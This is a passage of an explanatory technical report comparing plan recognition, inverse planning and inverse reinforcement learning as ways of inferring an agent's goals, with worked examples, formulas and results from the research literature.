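# Inverse planning, inverse reinforcement learning and plan recognition compared

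## What an observer infers, and from what

Plan recognition, inverse planning and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) are three families of methods for inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. The agent may be a person, a robot, a computer program or a dot moving across a screen. The observer is usually a program, though psychologists use the same mathematics to describe how people interpret one another's actions. The three families developed in different fields but overlap enough that researchers sometimes use the names interchangeably. The methods differ in what the observer must know beforehand, how it scores an explanation, and what kind of answer it produces.

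*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) illustrates its definition of the problem with a woman walking through a building with eleven rooms, A to K. She starts in room A. An observer sees her step into B, loses sight of her, and later sees her step from F into G. She could be on her way to C, I or K. The observer can ask three different questions about her walk.

The observer can first ask which destinations fit what she did. If she takes shortest routes, C is ruled out, because no shortest route from A to C goes from F into G, while I and K both remain possible. The observer can then ask how probable each of these is, using knowledge that the test of fit leaves out. For example, the observer may know that most people who come this way work in K, or that this particular woman tends to wander. A third question is what she values in general. She may be going to K because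 the coffee machine is there, in which case she will go somewhere else once somebody moves it. Roughly, plan recognition began with the question of fit, inverse planning with probability, and IRL with value.

### Goals, plans, policies and rewards

A goal is a condition the agent is trying to bring about, such as being in room K. A plan is a sequence of actions, or a hierarchy of steps, that leads to a goal. If Anna and Ben both want to be in the kitchen, but Anna takes the corridor and Ben cuts through the workshop, they have the same goal and different plans. An observer who knows only Ben's goal can expect him in the kitchen but doesn't know which route he will take.

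A plan covers only the situations it passes through, so if Ben finds the workshop locked, he needs a new plan. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state. *A Unifying Perspective of Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition* (Freedman and Zilberstein, 2019) defines a policy a little more simply, as a map from each state to the action or actions to take there. The version with probabilities is more useful here because real agents sometimes choose a worse action.

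A reward function assigns a number to every state or action, and the observer assumes that the agent maximises the long-run sum of those numbers. Suppose our walker wants only one cup, coffee has a reward of 10 and tea 6, and each step subtracts 1. In one building the coffee is three steps away and the tea two, so coffee gives her a total of 7 and tea 4, and her goal is the coffee room. In another building the coffee is nine steps away and the tea still two, so coffee gives her 1 and tea 4, and her goal is the tea room. Her goal differs between the buildings even though her tastes are the same. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) also distinguishes general preferences, which apply across situations, from goals, which arise afresh in each one, but the models it builds and tests cover only goals.

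This is the main argument for inferring rewards. An observer who had learned only "she goes for coffee" in the first building would have predicted the wrong room in the second. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) similarly argues that a reward function is a compact description of preferences, and that a learner can transfer it to another agent or to a setting with additional states.

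But the coffee example worked because the numbers were attached to coffee and tea. Had they been attached to "room K" and "room C", they would have been useless in a building with different rooms. Jara-Ettinger (2019), in *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning*, raises this objection to the usual practice of giving each state of the world its own number. He argues that such a table predicts the agent's next moves well but doesn't show where the rewards come from or what they will be somewhere new. Even a trip for coffee can combine several sources of reward and cost (the drink, the company, a meeting that starts soon), and an observer can't tell how many there are from the walk alone. So the transfer promised in the survey depends on the observer having described the world in the right terms before starting the inference.

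### Two models of the world

An observer can infer a goal from an action only by comparing the action with what else the agent could have done. The observer therefore needs a model of those options, and two kinds of model appear repeatedly in this literature.

A planning domain is a symbolic model: facts, an initial situation, and actions with preconditions, effects and costs. It contains no goal. A minimal one, for three rooms in a row, looks like this:

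- Facts: at(A), at(B), at(C).
- Initial situation: at(A) is true and the other two are false.
- Actions: move(A,B) requires at(A), makes at(B) true and at(A) false, and costs 1; likewise for the other doors.

A domain together with a goal, such as at(C), forms a planning problem, which a program called a planner can solve. A plan is optimal if no other plan for the goal costs less. Because the goal is separate from the domain, the observer can run the planner on each candidate goal in turn. Freedman and Zilberstein consider this the main advantage over the older approach, a plan library, which is a hand-written or learned collection of known plans and their steps. The observer can add a candidate goal without changing the domain, as long as the agent could reach that goal there, whereas a library must already contain a plan for it.

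The other model is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. The same three rooms again:

- States and actions: A, B and C; in each, the agent can stay or try a door.
- Transitions: the door from A to B sticks, so trying it leads to B with probability 0.9 and leaves the agent in A with probability 0.1; the other door always works.
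- Rewards and discount: −1 for every action, +10 on entering C; a reward that comes n steps later counts for 0.95 to the power n of its face value.

An IRL observer has everything in this list except the rewards, which are the unknown.

Unlike the basic planning domain, the MDP can represent chance and degrees of preference. But the planning domain is compact, since twenty yes-or-no facts can describe about a million situations without listing each one.

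An MDP can express a goal as a simple reward function. Baker and colleagues give their agent a small negative reward for every action until it reaches the goal, and zero reward afterwards, so the best policy is the quickest route there. But reducing a reward function such as "coffee 10, tea 6, each step −1" to a goal loses information, because no single condition, such as "be in the coffee room", captures its trade-off.

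### From a model to a probability

To get from a model of the world to a probability for each goal, the observer needs one more assumption, about how goals turn into actions. Call this the behavioural model. The strictest one says that the agent always follows an optimal plan. The most common looser one is the softmax rule, also called Boltzmann rationality, under which better actions are exponentially more likely:

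P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". In the simplest case, the value of an action is minus the cost of the lowest-cost route that starts with it. The parameter β (beta) sets how reliably the agent takes the best action. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows its behavior approaches that of the agent that never errs.

Now put our walker in a corridor with a left door and a right door. The kitchen is 3 steps away through the left door and 5 through the right. The library is 4 steps away through either. Set β to 1. If she wants the kitchen, the probability that she takes the left door is

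exp(−3) / (exp(−3) + exp(−5)) ≈ 0.88.

If she wants the library, the doors are equally good and the probability is 0.5. These two numbers are the likelihoods, one for each goal: how probable the observed action would be if that were her goal. The prior is how probable the observer thought each goal before seeing her move. Bayes' rule multiplies the two to give the posterior, the probability of each goal after the observation:

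P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

She takes the left door. If the observer thought the two goals equally probable beforehand, the posterior for the kitchen is 0.88 × 0.5 divided by (0.88 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), or about 0.64. If only one visitor in five goes to the kitchen, the posterior is about 0.31, and the library remains the better guess.

With equal priors, raising β to 2 moves the posterior for the kitchen only from 0.64 to 0.66, and no β, however high, takes it past two thirds. This is because the left door is also a sensible way to the library, so even a perfectly reliable agent might take it for either goal. If she takes the right door, which is a detour to the kitchen, the posterior for the kitchen is 0.19 at β = 1 but less than 0.0001 at β = 5. An observer who assumes the agent's choices are near-perfect will therefore drop a goal after a single odd step. Baker and colleagues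 note that, in general, a high β fits shortest paths very well and noisy ones very badly, while a low β fits most paths moderately and none closely.

### Where the names come from, and how they overlap

Plan recognition is the oldest of the three names and appears in the title of a conference paper by Schmidt and Sridharan (1977), *Plan Recognition Using a Hypothesize and Revise Paradigm*. In *The plan recognition problem*, Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson (1978) presented a system called BELIEVER, offered as a psychological theory of how human observers understand other people's actions. So the branch that now looks most like engineering began, at least in part, as psychology. Other early work grew out of particular applications. Kautz (1991) lists story understanding, the study of language in use and "intelligent" computer interfaces, and complains that nearly all of this work dealt with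 specific kinds of recognition in specific domains.

Inverse planning comes from cognitive science. Baker and colleagues started with an old idea from philosophy and research on infants, that we understand others by expecting them to pursue their goals efficiently. They turned it into a calculation that they could check against people's judgments. They based the name on "inverse graphics", a term from vision research for working back from an image to the scene that produced it.

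IRL comes from control theory and machine learning. Control theorists call the problem inverse optimal control and trace it to Rudolf Kalman's work in 1964. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the machine-learning version its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where the task is to extract the reward function from optimal behaviour in an MDP. The 2018 survey uses "inverse optimal control" only for learning the agent's policy, while some control theorists use it for recovering the reward and regard "IRL" as a misnomer.

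Terminology is even less consistent across the branches. Baker and colleagues write that action understanding can be described as "inverse planning" or "inverse reinforcement learning", apparently treating the terms as interchangeable. Jara-Ettinger treats all of theory of mind, the human ability to reason about other minds, as IRL. He adds that researchers disagree about what the reward function represents in a mind. Some have interpreted it as a goal, some as a desire, and some as an intention tied to one context. Kautz calls plan recognition the "inverse problem" of plan synthesis. Ramírez and Geffner call it "planning in reverse", and in a companion paper, *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (2016), they cite an earlier article by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe to explain why they consider only optimal plans. In *Goal Recognition over POMDPs*, published two years after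 their first paper, Ramírez and Geffner inferred a probability distribution over the goals of an agent acting in an MDP it can only partly observe. This fits the description of inverse planning above, but their abstract begins with the words "Plan recognition".

This report names methods by what the observer computes, even where a paper uses a different label. Plan recognition means inferring an agent's plan and goal by matching the observed actions against a plan library or against plans that a planner finds. When only the goal is inferred, it is called goal recognition. Inverse planning means inferring goals, and sometimes beliefs, by applying Bayes' rule to a probabilistic model of approximately rational planning. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function, usually from demonstrations, which are recorded trajectories of an agent pursuing its objective.

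Two methods fall near the borders between these approaches. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, Ramírez and Geffner (2010) give each goal a probability based on how much more it costs to reach the goal with a plan that fits the observations than with one that doesn't. Their method counts as plan recognition because the costs come from an ordinary planner, though its last step is the same as in inverse planning. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) use Bayes' rule to infer a probability distribution over reward functions, which counts as IRL.

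In the table, the candidate set is the list or space of goals or rewards that the observer considers possible.

| Method | Input | Candidate set | Scoring rule | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan recognition with a plan library | Some of the agent's actions; the library | Goals that have plans in the library | Does a stored plan contain the observed actions in order? | The goals and plans that fit |
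| Plan recognition with a planning domain | Some of the agent's actions; the domain | A list of goals | Does a cheapest plan contain the observed actions in order? Or: how much extra does it cost to comply with them? | The set of goals that fit; or a probability for each goal |
| Inverse planning | The agent's actions; an MDP without the goal; a prior; β | A list of goals, sometimes with beliefs | Likelihood under the softmax rule, times prior | A probability for each goal |
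| Inverse reinforcement learning | A whole policy, or demonstrations; an MDP without the rewards | A space of reward functions | Is the behaviour optimal, or nearly so, under this reward? | A reward function; in Bayesian versions, a distribution over reward functions |

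## Plan recognition, from consistent goals to ranked goals

### Explaining actions with a library of plans

In 1986 Henry Kautz and James Allen published a paper called *Generalized Plan Recognition*. They treated recognition as a covering problem, in which the observer looks for the smallest set of top-level plans that accounts for everything the agent did. Goldman, Geib and Miller (2013), in *A New Model of Plan Recognition*, credit it with framing all later discussion of the subject. (Their own paper first appeared in 1999.)

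Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, set the theory out in full. He concentrates on "keyhole" recognition, where the agent isn't arranging her behaviour so that others will understand it. The observer's plan library takes the form of an event hierarchy, with two kinds of link. One link means "is a kind of": making spaghetti is a kind of making noodles. The other means "is a step of": making noodles is a step of making a pasta dish. At the top stand what Kautz calls End events, which are things people do for their own sake and not as a step towards something else. Here is his smallest hierarchy, with four End events and their steps:

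- Go hiking: go to the woods.
- Hunt: get a gun, go to the woods.
- Rob a bank: get a gun, go to the bank.
- Cash a cheque: go to the bank.

An observer who sees a man get a gun can't deduce his goal from the plan library alone, because the fact that hunters get guns doesn't imply that people who get guns are hunters. Kautz therefore assumes that the library contains every plan and that every action is either an End event or a step of one. The observer can then conclude by elimination that the man is either hunting or robbing a bank.

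Next the man goes to the bank. By the same reasoning, this is a step of robbing a bank or of cashing a cheque. But he could still be a hunter who needs cash for the trip, so the observer can't yet conclude that he will rob the bank. Kautz therefore also assumes that there are as few End events as the observations allow. One robbery explains both actions, whereas hunting and cashing a cheque are two plans, so the observer concludes that the man is robbing the bank. If the observer then learns that he isn't, the minimum rises to two, and the observer concludes that he is hunting and cashing a cheque.

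The observer's conclusions follow from these assumptions by ordinary deduction. When several smallest explanations remain, the observer may conclude whatever they have in common. In Kautz's cooking example, a cook starts to make noodles, and the library contains three pasta dishes: spaghetti marinara, spaghetti pesto and fettuccine Alfredo. The observer knows that the cook won't make Alfredo sauce, perhaps because there is no cream in the house. Both remaining dishes use spaghetti, so the observer can conclude that the noodles are spaghetti and that the cook will boil water, but not yet which sauce she will make.

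The theory also handles an agent who is carrying out two plans at once. In Kautz's example, a computer user copies the file "foo" to "bar", copies "jack" to "sprat", and then deletes "foo". The library has two plans that involve copying and deleting. To rename a file, the user copies it and deletes the original. To modify a file safely, the user makes a backup copy, edits the original and deletes the backup. Deleting "foo" fits only the plan of renaming "foo" to "bar", so the user must also be either renaming or modifying "jack", and the observer needs to see another command to find out which.

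Kautz acknowledges that, because he assumes the plan library is complete, the observer can recognise only plans that somebody put in it. He considered letting the observer build new plans by chaining the preconditions and effects of actions, but decided against this because the number of possible plans would be infinite and he had no way to control the search. The theory also has trouble with mistakes, since it assumes that every act has a purpose. He suggests adding an End event called "Error", which can have any single action as its only step. But explaining one observed action as an error then takes no more End events than explaining it as part of a real plan, so the observer can't reject the error explanation until it sees more actions.

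### Pruning the goals that don't fit

Lesh and Etzioni (1995), in *A Sound and Fast Goal Recognizer*, also looked for explanations consistent with the observed actions, but they wanted a program fast enough to use, so they tried to identify only the goal and not the plan. Their observer has a list of possible goals and a description of each type of action, with its preconditions and effects, but no stored plans.

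They count a goal as consistent if some plan for it begins with the observed actions and contains no irrelevant ones. An action is relevant if it contributes to the goal or to another action in the plan. This is a much weaker requirement than efficiency, as their Unix example shows. A user first changes to a directory called "papers". She might be looking for a file or checking how much memory the directory takes up, but she isn't looking for a free printer, because changing directory doesn't help with that. Then she lists the directory's contents. This is a clumsy way to find the memory use, since Unix has a single command for that, but she could add up the sizes of the listed files, so the goal is still consistent. Finally she searches the text of one file for the word "motivating". This doesn't help her find the memory use, so that goal is no longer consistent.

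To avoid examining every plan for every goal, Lesh and Etzioni build a graph. Its nodes are the observed actions, the types of action the user might still take, and the candidate goals. An edge from one node to another means that the first might help bring about the second. The program starts with every possible edge and deletes those that can't be right. For example, it deletes an edge from one action to another if no effect of the first matches a precondition of the second, and any edge from a later action to an earlier one. If an observed action then has no path to a goal, the program deletes that goal. In a small version of the Unix example with three goals, only "find a file named paper.tex that contains 'motivating'" remains.

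Lesh and Etzioni proved that the algorithm is sound, meaning it never rejects a goal that is consistent under their assumptions. It isn't complete, so it may keep goals it should reject, though it rejected most of them in their experiments. They tested it on commands typed by users, with 249 goal schemas (patterns such as "find a file with some name") and 22 action schemas. Processing each command took an average of 1.4 seconds of CPU time on an early 1990s workstation.

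The soundness guarantee depends on the user never doing anything irrelevant. If she interrupts her search to check the printer queue, the program will find no path from that command to her real goal and will reject the goal, unless the list of candidates includes one that combines both goals.

### When several explanations fit

Suppose that on a given day one man in a million robs a bank, one in a thousand goes hunting and one in fifty cashes a cheque. If hunting and cashing cheques are independent, one man in fifty thousand does both. The innocent explanation of the gun and the trip to the bank is then twenty times as probable as the robbery, even though it needs two plans instead of one.

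This is the main objection to choosing explanations by consistency and simplicity alone. Kautz partly accepts it. He writes that his theory is too weak in some domains, where the observer needs the most likely plan rather than a list of all the plans that fit, and that it should be possible to add probabilities. Goldman and colleagues make the same objection more sharply, and credit Eugene Charniak and Robert Goldman with the reply that plan recognition should be Bayesian inference. Bayes' rule also explains why preferring fewer plans works as well as it does. If all plans are about equally common, each additional plan multiplies the probability of the explanation by another small number, so the explanation with the fewest plans is the most probable. A single-plan explanation is less probable than one with more plans only when its plan is rare enough, as bank robbery is.

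Charniak and Goldman (1991), in *Probabilistic Abduction for Plan Recognition*, describe how to put this into practice. The observer has a knowledge base of facts about the world and a set of rules for turning the relevant part of it into a Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a graph in which each node is something that may be true, with a probability that depends on the nodes pointing to it. The observer evaluates the network and picks the most probable plans.

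Goldman and colleagues kept the library and the probabilities but started from a model of how an agent carries out plans over time. The agent first chooses a set of plans, which determines the actions she could take next, called the pending set. She takes one of these actions, and the pending set changes as new steps become possible. The observer reasons backwards through this process.

One benefit is that the observer can learn from what the agent doesn't do. In their example, an operator on a space station opens an access panel and starts a generator. She does these two things whether she wants more electrical power or more oxygen, but for oxygen she must also start the oxygen generator. If the two goals were equally probable beforehand, they still are. Suppose she then checks the temperature and turns up the thermostat, which are the two steps of an unrelated job. If she wanted power,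 this job was all she had left to do, but if she wanted oxygen, she twice chose another action over starting the oxygen generator. Goldman and colleagues' program treats all pending actions as equally likely, so it gives those two choices a probability of ½ × ½, or one quarter. The probability that she wanted power therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Kautz's observer can't draw this conclusion, because it has no way to represent an action that hasn't happened yet but still might.

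The model also takes account of circumstances. The operator is more likely to want extra power before a spacewalk, and more likely to want oxygen if oxygen levels have just dropped. Goldman and colleagues offer a formal model with a proof-of-concept program, which they don't claim is efficient. Geib and Goldman (2009) later developed a recognition algorithm in which the plan library is a kind of grammar. The algorithm parses the observed actions, roughly as a linguist parses a sentence, and attaches probabilities to the results.

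Plan recognition researchers were ranking plans by probability as early as 1991, well before the work on inverse planning in the previous section. Defining plan recognition as the search for goals that are logically consistent with an agent's actions therefore fits Kautz's theory and Lesh and Etzioni's program, but not the whole field.

### Replacing the library with a planner

Even with probabilities, someone still has to fill the library with plans, which is particularly hard when agents pursue several goals at once. A library may have a plan for making tea and a plan for making toast, but an agent who wants both may make them in a single trip to the kitchen instead of carrying out one plan after the other. Ramírez and Geffner point out that without a model of the actions, it isn't clear when two plans can be combined into one.

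*Plan Recognition as Planning* (2009) lets the observer construct plans from preconditions and effects, an option Kautz had turned down. By then, planning programs could search well enough to make this practical. The observer also needs far fewer plans than Kautz had feared, because a perfectly rational agent would follow only optimal ones.

The observer starts with a planning domain, a list of candidate goals, and a sequence of observed actions. A plan satisfies the observations if it contains all the observed actions in the same order, with any number of other actions in between. The plan a, b, c, d, e, a satisfies the observations b, d, a. It also satisfies a, c, a, but not b, d, c, because c comes before d in the plan. Allowing gaps matters in practice because the observer may lose sight of the agent for a while, as happened with the woman in the eleven-room building.

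The answer is the optimal goal set, which contains each candidate goal that has at least one cheapest plan satisfying the observations. But an ordinary planner accepts only a domain and a goal, and has no place to enter observations. Ramírez and Geffner get round this by turning the observations into extra goals:

1. For each observed action, they add a new fact to the domain, which works like a stamp on a card. All the stamps are missing at the start.
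2. They add a copy of each observed action. The copy does what the original does and also gives the agent the stamp. It requires the stamp for the previous observed action, so the agent has to collect them in order.
3. They ask the planner for the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches the goal.
4. They ask for the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches the goal and collects every stamp.
5. If the costs are equal, the goal belongs to the optimal goal set. If the stamps cost extra, it doesn't.

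In the building, the woman's stamps are for moving from A to B and from F to G. She can collect both on a shortest route to I or K. She would need a detour to collect both on the way to C, so C is no longer a candidate goal.

In a second example, Ramírez and Geffner use six lettered blocks stacked in a tower that reads S, T, A, R, E, Y from top to bottom. A robot arm that can hold one block at a time will build a tower that spells "year", "yeast" or "tray". The observer sees the arm lift T off A, later lift R off E, and later still pick T up from the table. According to the paper, the lowest-cost plan for each word has a cost of 14. Including the observed actions raises the cost for "year" and "yeast" but not for "tray", so "tray" is the only goal left.

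It's easy to see why. "Year" has no T in it, so there is no reason to pick T up again. In "yeast" the T goes at the bottom, and the arm can put it on the table once and leave it there. In "tray" the T goes on top, so the arm has to set it aside and fetch it at the end. (The figure of 14 for "tray" looks like a slip. T, R and A each have to move twice, S and E once, and each move takes two actions, which makes 16. The conclusion is the same, because the test only compares the cost for "tray" with and without the observations.)

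An exact answer took the optimal planner around 20 minutes per problem in a larger set of 778 blocks problems, each with about 20 candidate words. On average, 10.3 words remained after the observer had seen a tenth of the actions in a plan, 2.1 after half of them and 1.2 after all of them.

Ramírez and Geffner also tried two approximations. One uses a faster planner that doesn't guarantee an optimal plan, and keeps the goals whose plans include the most observed actions. The other does no search and works from a rough estimate of the plan. On the blocks problems, the first took 8 to 24 seconds and the second less than half a second. They measured each approximation's agreement with the exact method by dividing the number of goals both kept by the number either kept. Agreement ranged from 59% to 96% for the faster planner, depending on how much the observer had seen, and from 74% to 94% for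 the rough estimate. On a navigation task, both approximations agreed completely with the exact method once the observer had seen 30% of the actions.

### Ranking goals by the cost of complying

The optimal goal set can exclude an agent's true goal, because real agents don't always take an optimal route. Ramírez and Geffner (2010) illustrate this with an example called Noisy Walk. An agent starts in the middle of the bottom row of an 11-by-11 grid and heads for one of six goals, A to F. A horizontal or vertical step costs 1 and a diagonal step costs √2. The agent goes to E but wanders a little on the way, so its path isn't part of a shortest route to any of the six goals. The 2009 method therefore rules out all of them, including E.

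The new method ranks the goals instead. For each goal, the observer asks the planner for two costs: the cost of the cheapest plan that complies with the observations, and the cost of the cheapest plan that doesn't. The difference between them is written Δ (delta):

Δ(goal) = cost when complying − cost when not complying

If Δ is large, the agent went out of its way to do what the observer saw, which counts against the goal. If Δ is negative, the agent would have had to go out of its way to avoid doing it, which counts in the goal's favour. Ramírez and Geffner turn the difference into a likelihood with the same exponential rule that the previous section used for single actions. They take the probability of complying to be proportional to exp(−β × cost when complying), and likewise for not complying. Since the two probabilities must add up to one,

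P(observations | goal) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × Δ)).

Bayes' rule then combines this with the prior probability of each goal.

After six steps of the Noisy Walk, the shortest route to A that includes those steps has length 7 + 3√2, or about 11.2. The shortest route that doesn't include them has length 1 + 5√2, or about 8.1. The difference, Δ, is therefore about 3.2 for A, but only about 0.8 for C. With β = 1, the likelihoods are 0.04 for A and 0.30 for C, so if the two goals were equally probable at the start, C is now more than seven times as probable as A. The most probable goals change as the walk goes on. Up to step 3 they are A, B and C, after step 7 they are D and C, and after step 11 only E is left.

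Δ is the cost of reaching a goal while complying with the observations, minus the cost of reaching it without complying. At the end of their earlier paper, Ramírez and Geffner had suggested a simpler measure, which is how much more it costs to comply than to follow the lowest-cost plan of all. An example with three goals, L, M and R, in a grid without diagonal steps shows why they changed it. All three goals lie above the agent, but only M is directly above it. The agent's first step is upwards, which is part of a lowest-cost route to each goal, so the simpler measure is zero for all three. But an agent heading for L or R could have started sideways at no extra cost, while an agent heading for M would have needed two more steps. So Δ is −2 for M and 0 for the others. With β = 1 and equal priors, M gets a probability of 0.47 and L and R get 0.27 each.

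In the corridor from the previous section, the formula gives the same likelihoods as the softmax rule. When the walker takes the left door, Δ is −2 for the kitchen and 0 for the library, so the likelihoods are 0.88 and 0.5.

The agreement doesn't always hold, because Ramírez and Geffner's formula includes an approximation. In principle, the observer should add up the probabilities of all the plans that comply with the observations and, separately, of all those that don't. The formula uses only the best plan of each kind. If a goal has four equally good plans and only one of them contains the observed actions, the likelihood should be about one quarter, but the formula gives one half.

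In open spaces the gap can be much wider. For example, an agent on a grid without diagonal moves might take its first three steps to the right. If its goal is three cells to the right and three up, only one of the 20 shortest routes begins that way, but the formula still gives a likelihood of one half. If the goal is six cells straight to the right, the only shortest route begins that way, and the formula gives 0.88 with β = 1. The observations favour the goal straight ahead by 20 to 1 if only shortest routes count, but by less than 2 to 1 under the formula. Ramírez and Geffner say the approximation is reasonable when lower-cost plans are much more likely than higher-cost ones and the best plans of each kind are unique or differ in cost. Open grids usually don't meet the uniqueness condition.

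The 2009 method worked best with a modified planner, but this one can use a standard planner. Each observed action leaves a mark when the agent performs it in the observed order. The planner solves for each candidate goal twice, once requiring the last mark to be present and once requiring it to be absent, so 20 goals mean 40 planning problems. Any standard planner that accepts such requirements will work.

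Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six domains with three planner settings. The first used an optimal planner. The other two used LAMA, which finds good but not necessarily optimal plans. In one, LAMA kept improving its plans for up to 240 seconds per recognition problem, and in the other it stopped at the first plan it found. The table gives the results when the observer had seen half of the agent's actions. Accuracy is the share of problems in which the true goal was among those ranked most likely.

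| Domain | Candidate goals (average) | Optimal planner | LAMA, up to 240 seconds | LAMA, first plan only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling words with blocks | 20 | 100%, 1,423 s | 100%, 242 s | 54%, 53 s |
| Moving keys around a grid | 7.5 | 100%, 203 s | 100%, 72 s | 100%, 9 s |
| Attacks on computer servers | 15 | 100%, 104 s | 100%, 195 s | 100%, 4 s |
| Delivering packages | 10 | 100%, 813 s | 100%, 239 s | 100%, 5 s |
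| A student's movements on campus | 2 | 100%, 1.1 s | 100%, 1.3 s | 80%, 0.8 s |
| Preparing a meal | 3 | 100%, 219 s | 100%, 81 s | 100%, 0.7 s |

Ramírez and Geffner conclude that the quickest setting is "not lagging far behind in quality". That is fair for most of the domains but not for the blocks domain. When the observer had seen only a tenth of the actions there, the quickest setting never ranked the true goal first. The optimal planner always did, though it tied the true goal with five others on average. A less thorough planner gets both costs slightly wrong, and these errors matter because the score depends on the difference between the costs, which may be only a step or two.

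The conditions were also favourable, because the experimenters generated each plan themselves and took the observations straight from it. The observer therefore had a correct model of the domain, the true goal was on the list, and no observation was false. Each figure is an average over only 15 problems. Still, the table shows that a standard planner can recover goals when the model is right, even in the campus and meal domains, where the hidden plans weren't optimal.

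Actions must also have deterministic outcomes, and both the agent and the observer must know the initial situation. Ramírez and Geffner dropped these restrictions a year later, in the work on partly informed agents mentioned in the previous section.

### Faulty observations

In Noisy Walk, the agent behaves imperfectly. But observations can be wrong even when the agent behaves perfectly, for instance because a sensor fails or malware hides its tracks. *Plan Recognition as Planning Revisited* (Sohrabi, Riabov and Udrea, 2016) gives an example in which an agent may be heading for A or B, and a sensor reports it in a cell that isn't on any permitted route to B. No plan for B can comply with the observations, so Ramírez and Geffner's method gives B a probability of zero, even though the sensor may have been wrong.

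Sohrabi and colleagues observe facts about the world, such as the agent's location, rather than actions. Relative to a plan, they call an observation noisy if nothing in the plan would have made the observed fact true, and missing if the plan would have made an observable fact true but nobody reported it. A plan's score is its ordinary cost plus a penalty of 2 for each missing observation and 4 for each noisy one. They build the penalties into the planning domain by adding an action that lets the planner discard an observation for a penalty, so a plan's cost in the new domain equals its score.

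They also generate many plans instead of two per goal. One version finds the 1,000 lowest-cost plans for any of the goals, and another finds 50 plans that differ from one another by a set amount. The probability of a goal is the sum of the probabilities of its plans, so having many good plans makes a goal more probable. The plan probabilities are rather crude. A plan's probability falls linearly, not exponentially, as its share of the total score of all the plans rises. With 1,000 plans that share is tiny, so a low-cost plan and a fairly high-cost one get almost the same probability unless the user adjusts a constant. The method therefore comes close to counting how many of the generated plans lead to each goal.

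Sohrabi and colleagues added two false observations to each sequence, about 12% of the total. They counted a success whenever a method ranked the true goal first or gave it a probability above 0.05. Ramírez and Geffner's method succeeded in 35% of these problems, the version with the 1,000 best plans in 46%, and the version with 50 varied plans in 79%. The effect was greatest in a grid domain with five candidate goals, where Ramírez and Geffner's method ranked the true goal first in 81% of the problems when the record was complete and accurate, but in none when the two false observations were added.

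The threshold of 0.05 is lenient, though, particularly when there are only two or three candidates. The tolerance also has drawbacks when the observations are good. In the campus domain, with two candidate goals and a complete and accurate record, the older method ranked the true goal first every time, but the version with varied plans did so in only 56% of problems, little better than chance. The version with the lowest-cost plans did as well as the older method there, but it often ran out of time in the server-attack domain. So an observer has a strong reason to switch to the varied plans only if its sensors are unreliable.

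The older method also did much worse in this study than in Ramírez and Geffner's own tests. On server attacks with a complete and accurate record, Sohrabi and colleagues measured an accuracy of about 40%, where Ramírez and Geffner had reported 100%. But Ramírez and Geffner used 15 goals and optimal plans in this domain, while Sohrabi and colleagues used 20 goals and a mixture of optimal and suboptimal plans. This suggests that the high figures in the table depend a good deal on how the experimenters chose the plans.

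### A simpler cost difference

Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, returned to a measure that Ramírez and Geffner had suggested and then replaced. It is the lowest cost of any plan that complies with the observations, minus the lowest cost of any plan. When the observations cover the agent's first steps without gaps, this difference is how much those steps have added to the lowest possible cost of reaching the goal. Masters and Sardina used it in place of Δ in the 2010 probability formula. They report that, in route-finding problems, it gives the same results as Δ under all but one set of conditions and takes less than half the time.

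The two measures differ only when every lowest-cost plan for a goal complies with the observations. If at least one doesn't, the lowest-cost plan overall and the lowest-cost plan that doesn't comply have the same cost, so the measures are equal. If they all comply, Δ is negative, while the excess cost is zero, its minimum. This happens with goal M, directly above the agent, which the simpler measure ranks equal with L and R. In the corridor, the simpler measure leaves the kitchen and the library at 0.5 each, where the fuller one raised the kitchen to 0.64. The simpler measure therefore saves time but loses the evidence that an agent took the only sensible route to a goal.

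The observer can calculate the cost of an optimal plan for each goal before the agent has moved, because it doesn't depend on the observations. Masters and Sardina found that on a map the observer can also ignore most of the agent's path. The optimal route to any goal that is consistent with the observations consists of the path walked so far and the shortest route from the agent's present position. The first part is the same for every goal, so it doesn't affect their order. If the priors are equal, the ranking depends only on how much closer the agent is to each goal now than when it started.

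Their example is an airport. Suppose a traveller enters through a door 300 metres from gate 1 and 400 metres from gate 2, and a camera later records her 100 metres from gate 1 and 250 metres from gate 2. She is now 200 metres closer to gate 1 but only 150 metres closer to gate 2, so gate 1 ranks first. The ranking is the same whether she came straight from the door or spent an hour criss-crossing the terminal for a newspaper and a coffee.

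## Inverse planning, which inverts a model of how agents plan

Most people who watched the airport traveller criss-cross the terminal for an hour would draw some conclusion, perhaps that she was looking for something or had changed her mind about where to go. Inverse planning began as an attempt to explain how people reach such conclusions. Baker and colleagues open their 2009 paper with a woman who is walking down a street when she suddenly pauses, turns and runs back the other way. She may be acting erratically on the way to her goal, may have changed her mind, or may have just posted a letter and be heading to her next goal. The researchers built a model for each explanation and compared the models with people's judgments.

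### From a maze to a probability for each goal

The agents in the experiments are dots that move through simple mazes, each modelled as an MDP. On each turn the agent can stay where it is or step to any of the eight neighbouring squares, unless a wall is in the way. A horizontal or vertical step costs 1 and a diagonal step costs √2. Staying put also costs 1, so the agent has a reason to keep moving. Every step takes the agent where it intended to go, and the costs stop once it reaches its goal.

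The observer knows all of this except the goal. It gets from the dot's movements to a probability for each goal as follows:

1. It picks a candidate goal and calculates the expected cost of reaching it from every square.
2. It gives each action a value, which is minus the cost of the step and of the expected journey after it.
3. It turns these values into probabilities with the softmax rule.
4. It multiplies together the probabilities of the steps the agent took. The product is the likelihood of that goal.
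5. It does the same for the other goals and combines the likelihoods with the priors by Bayes' rule.

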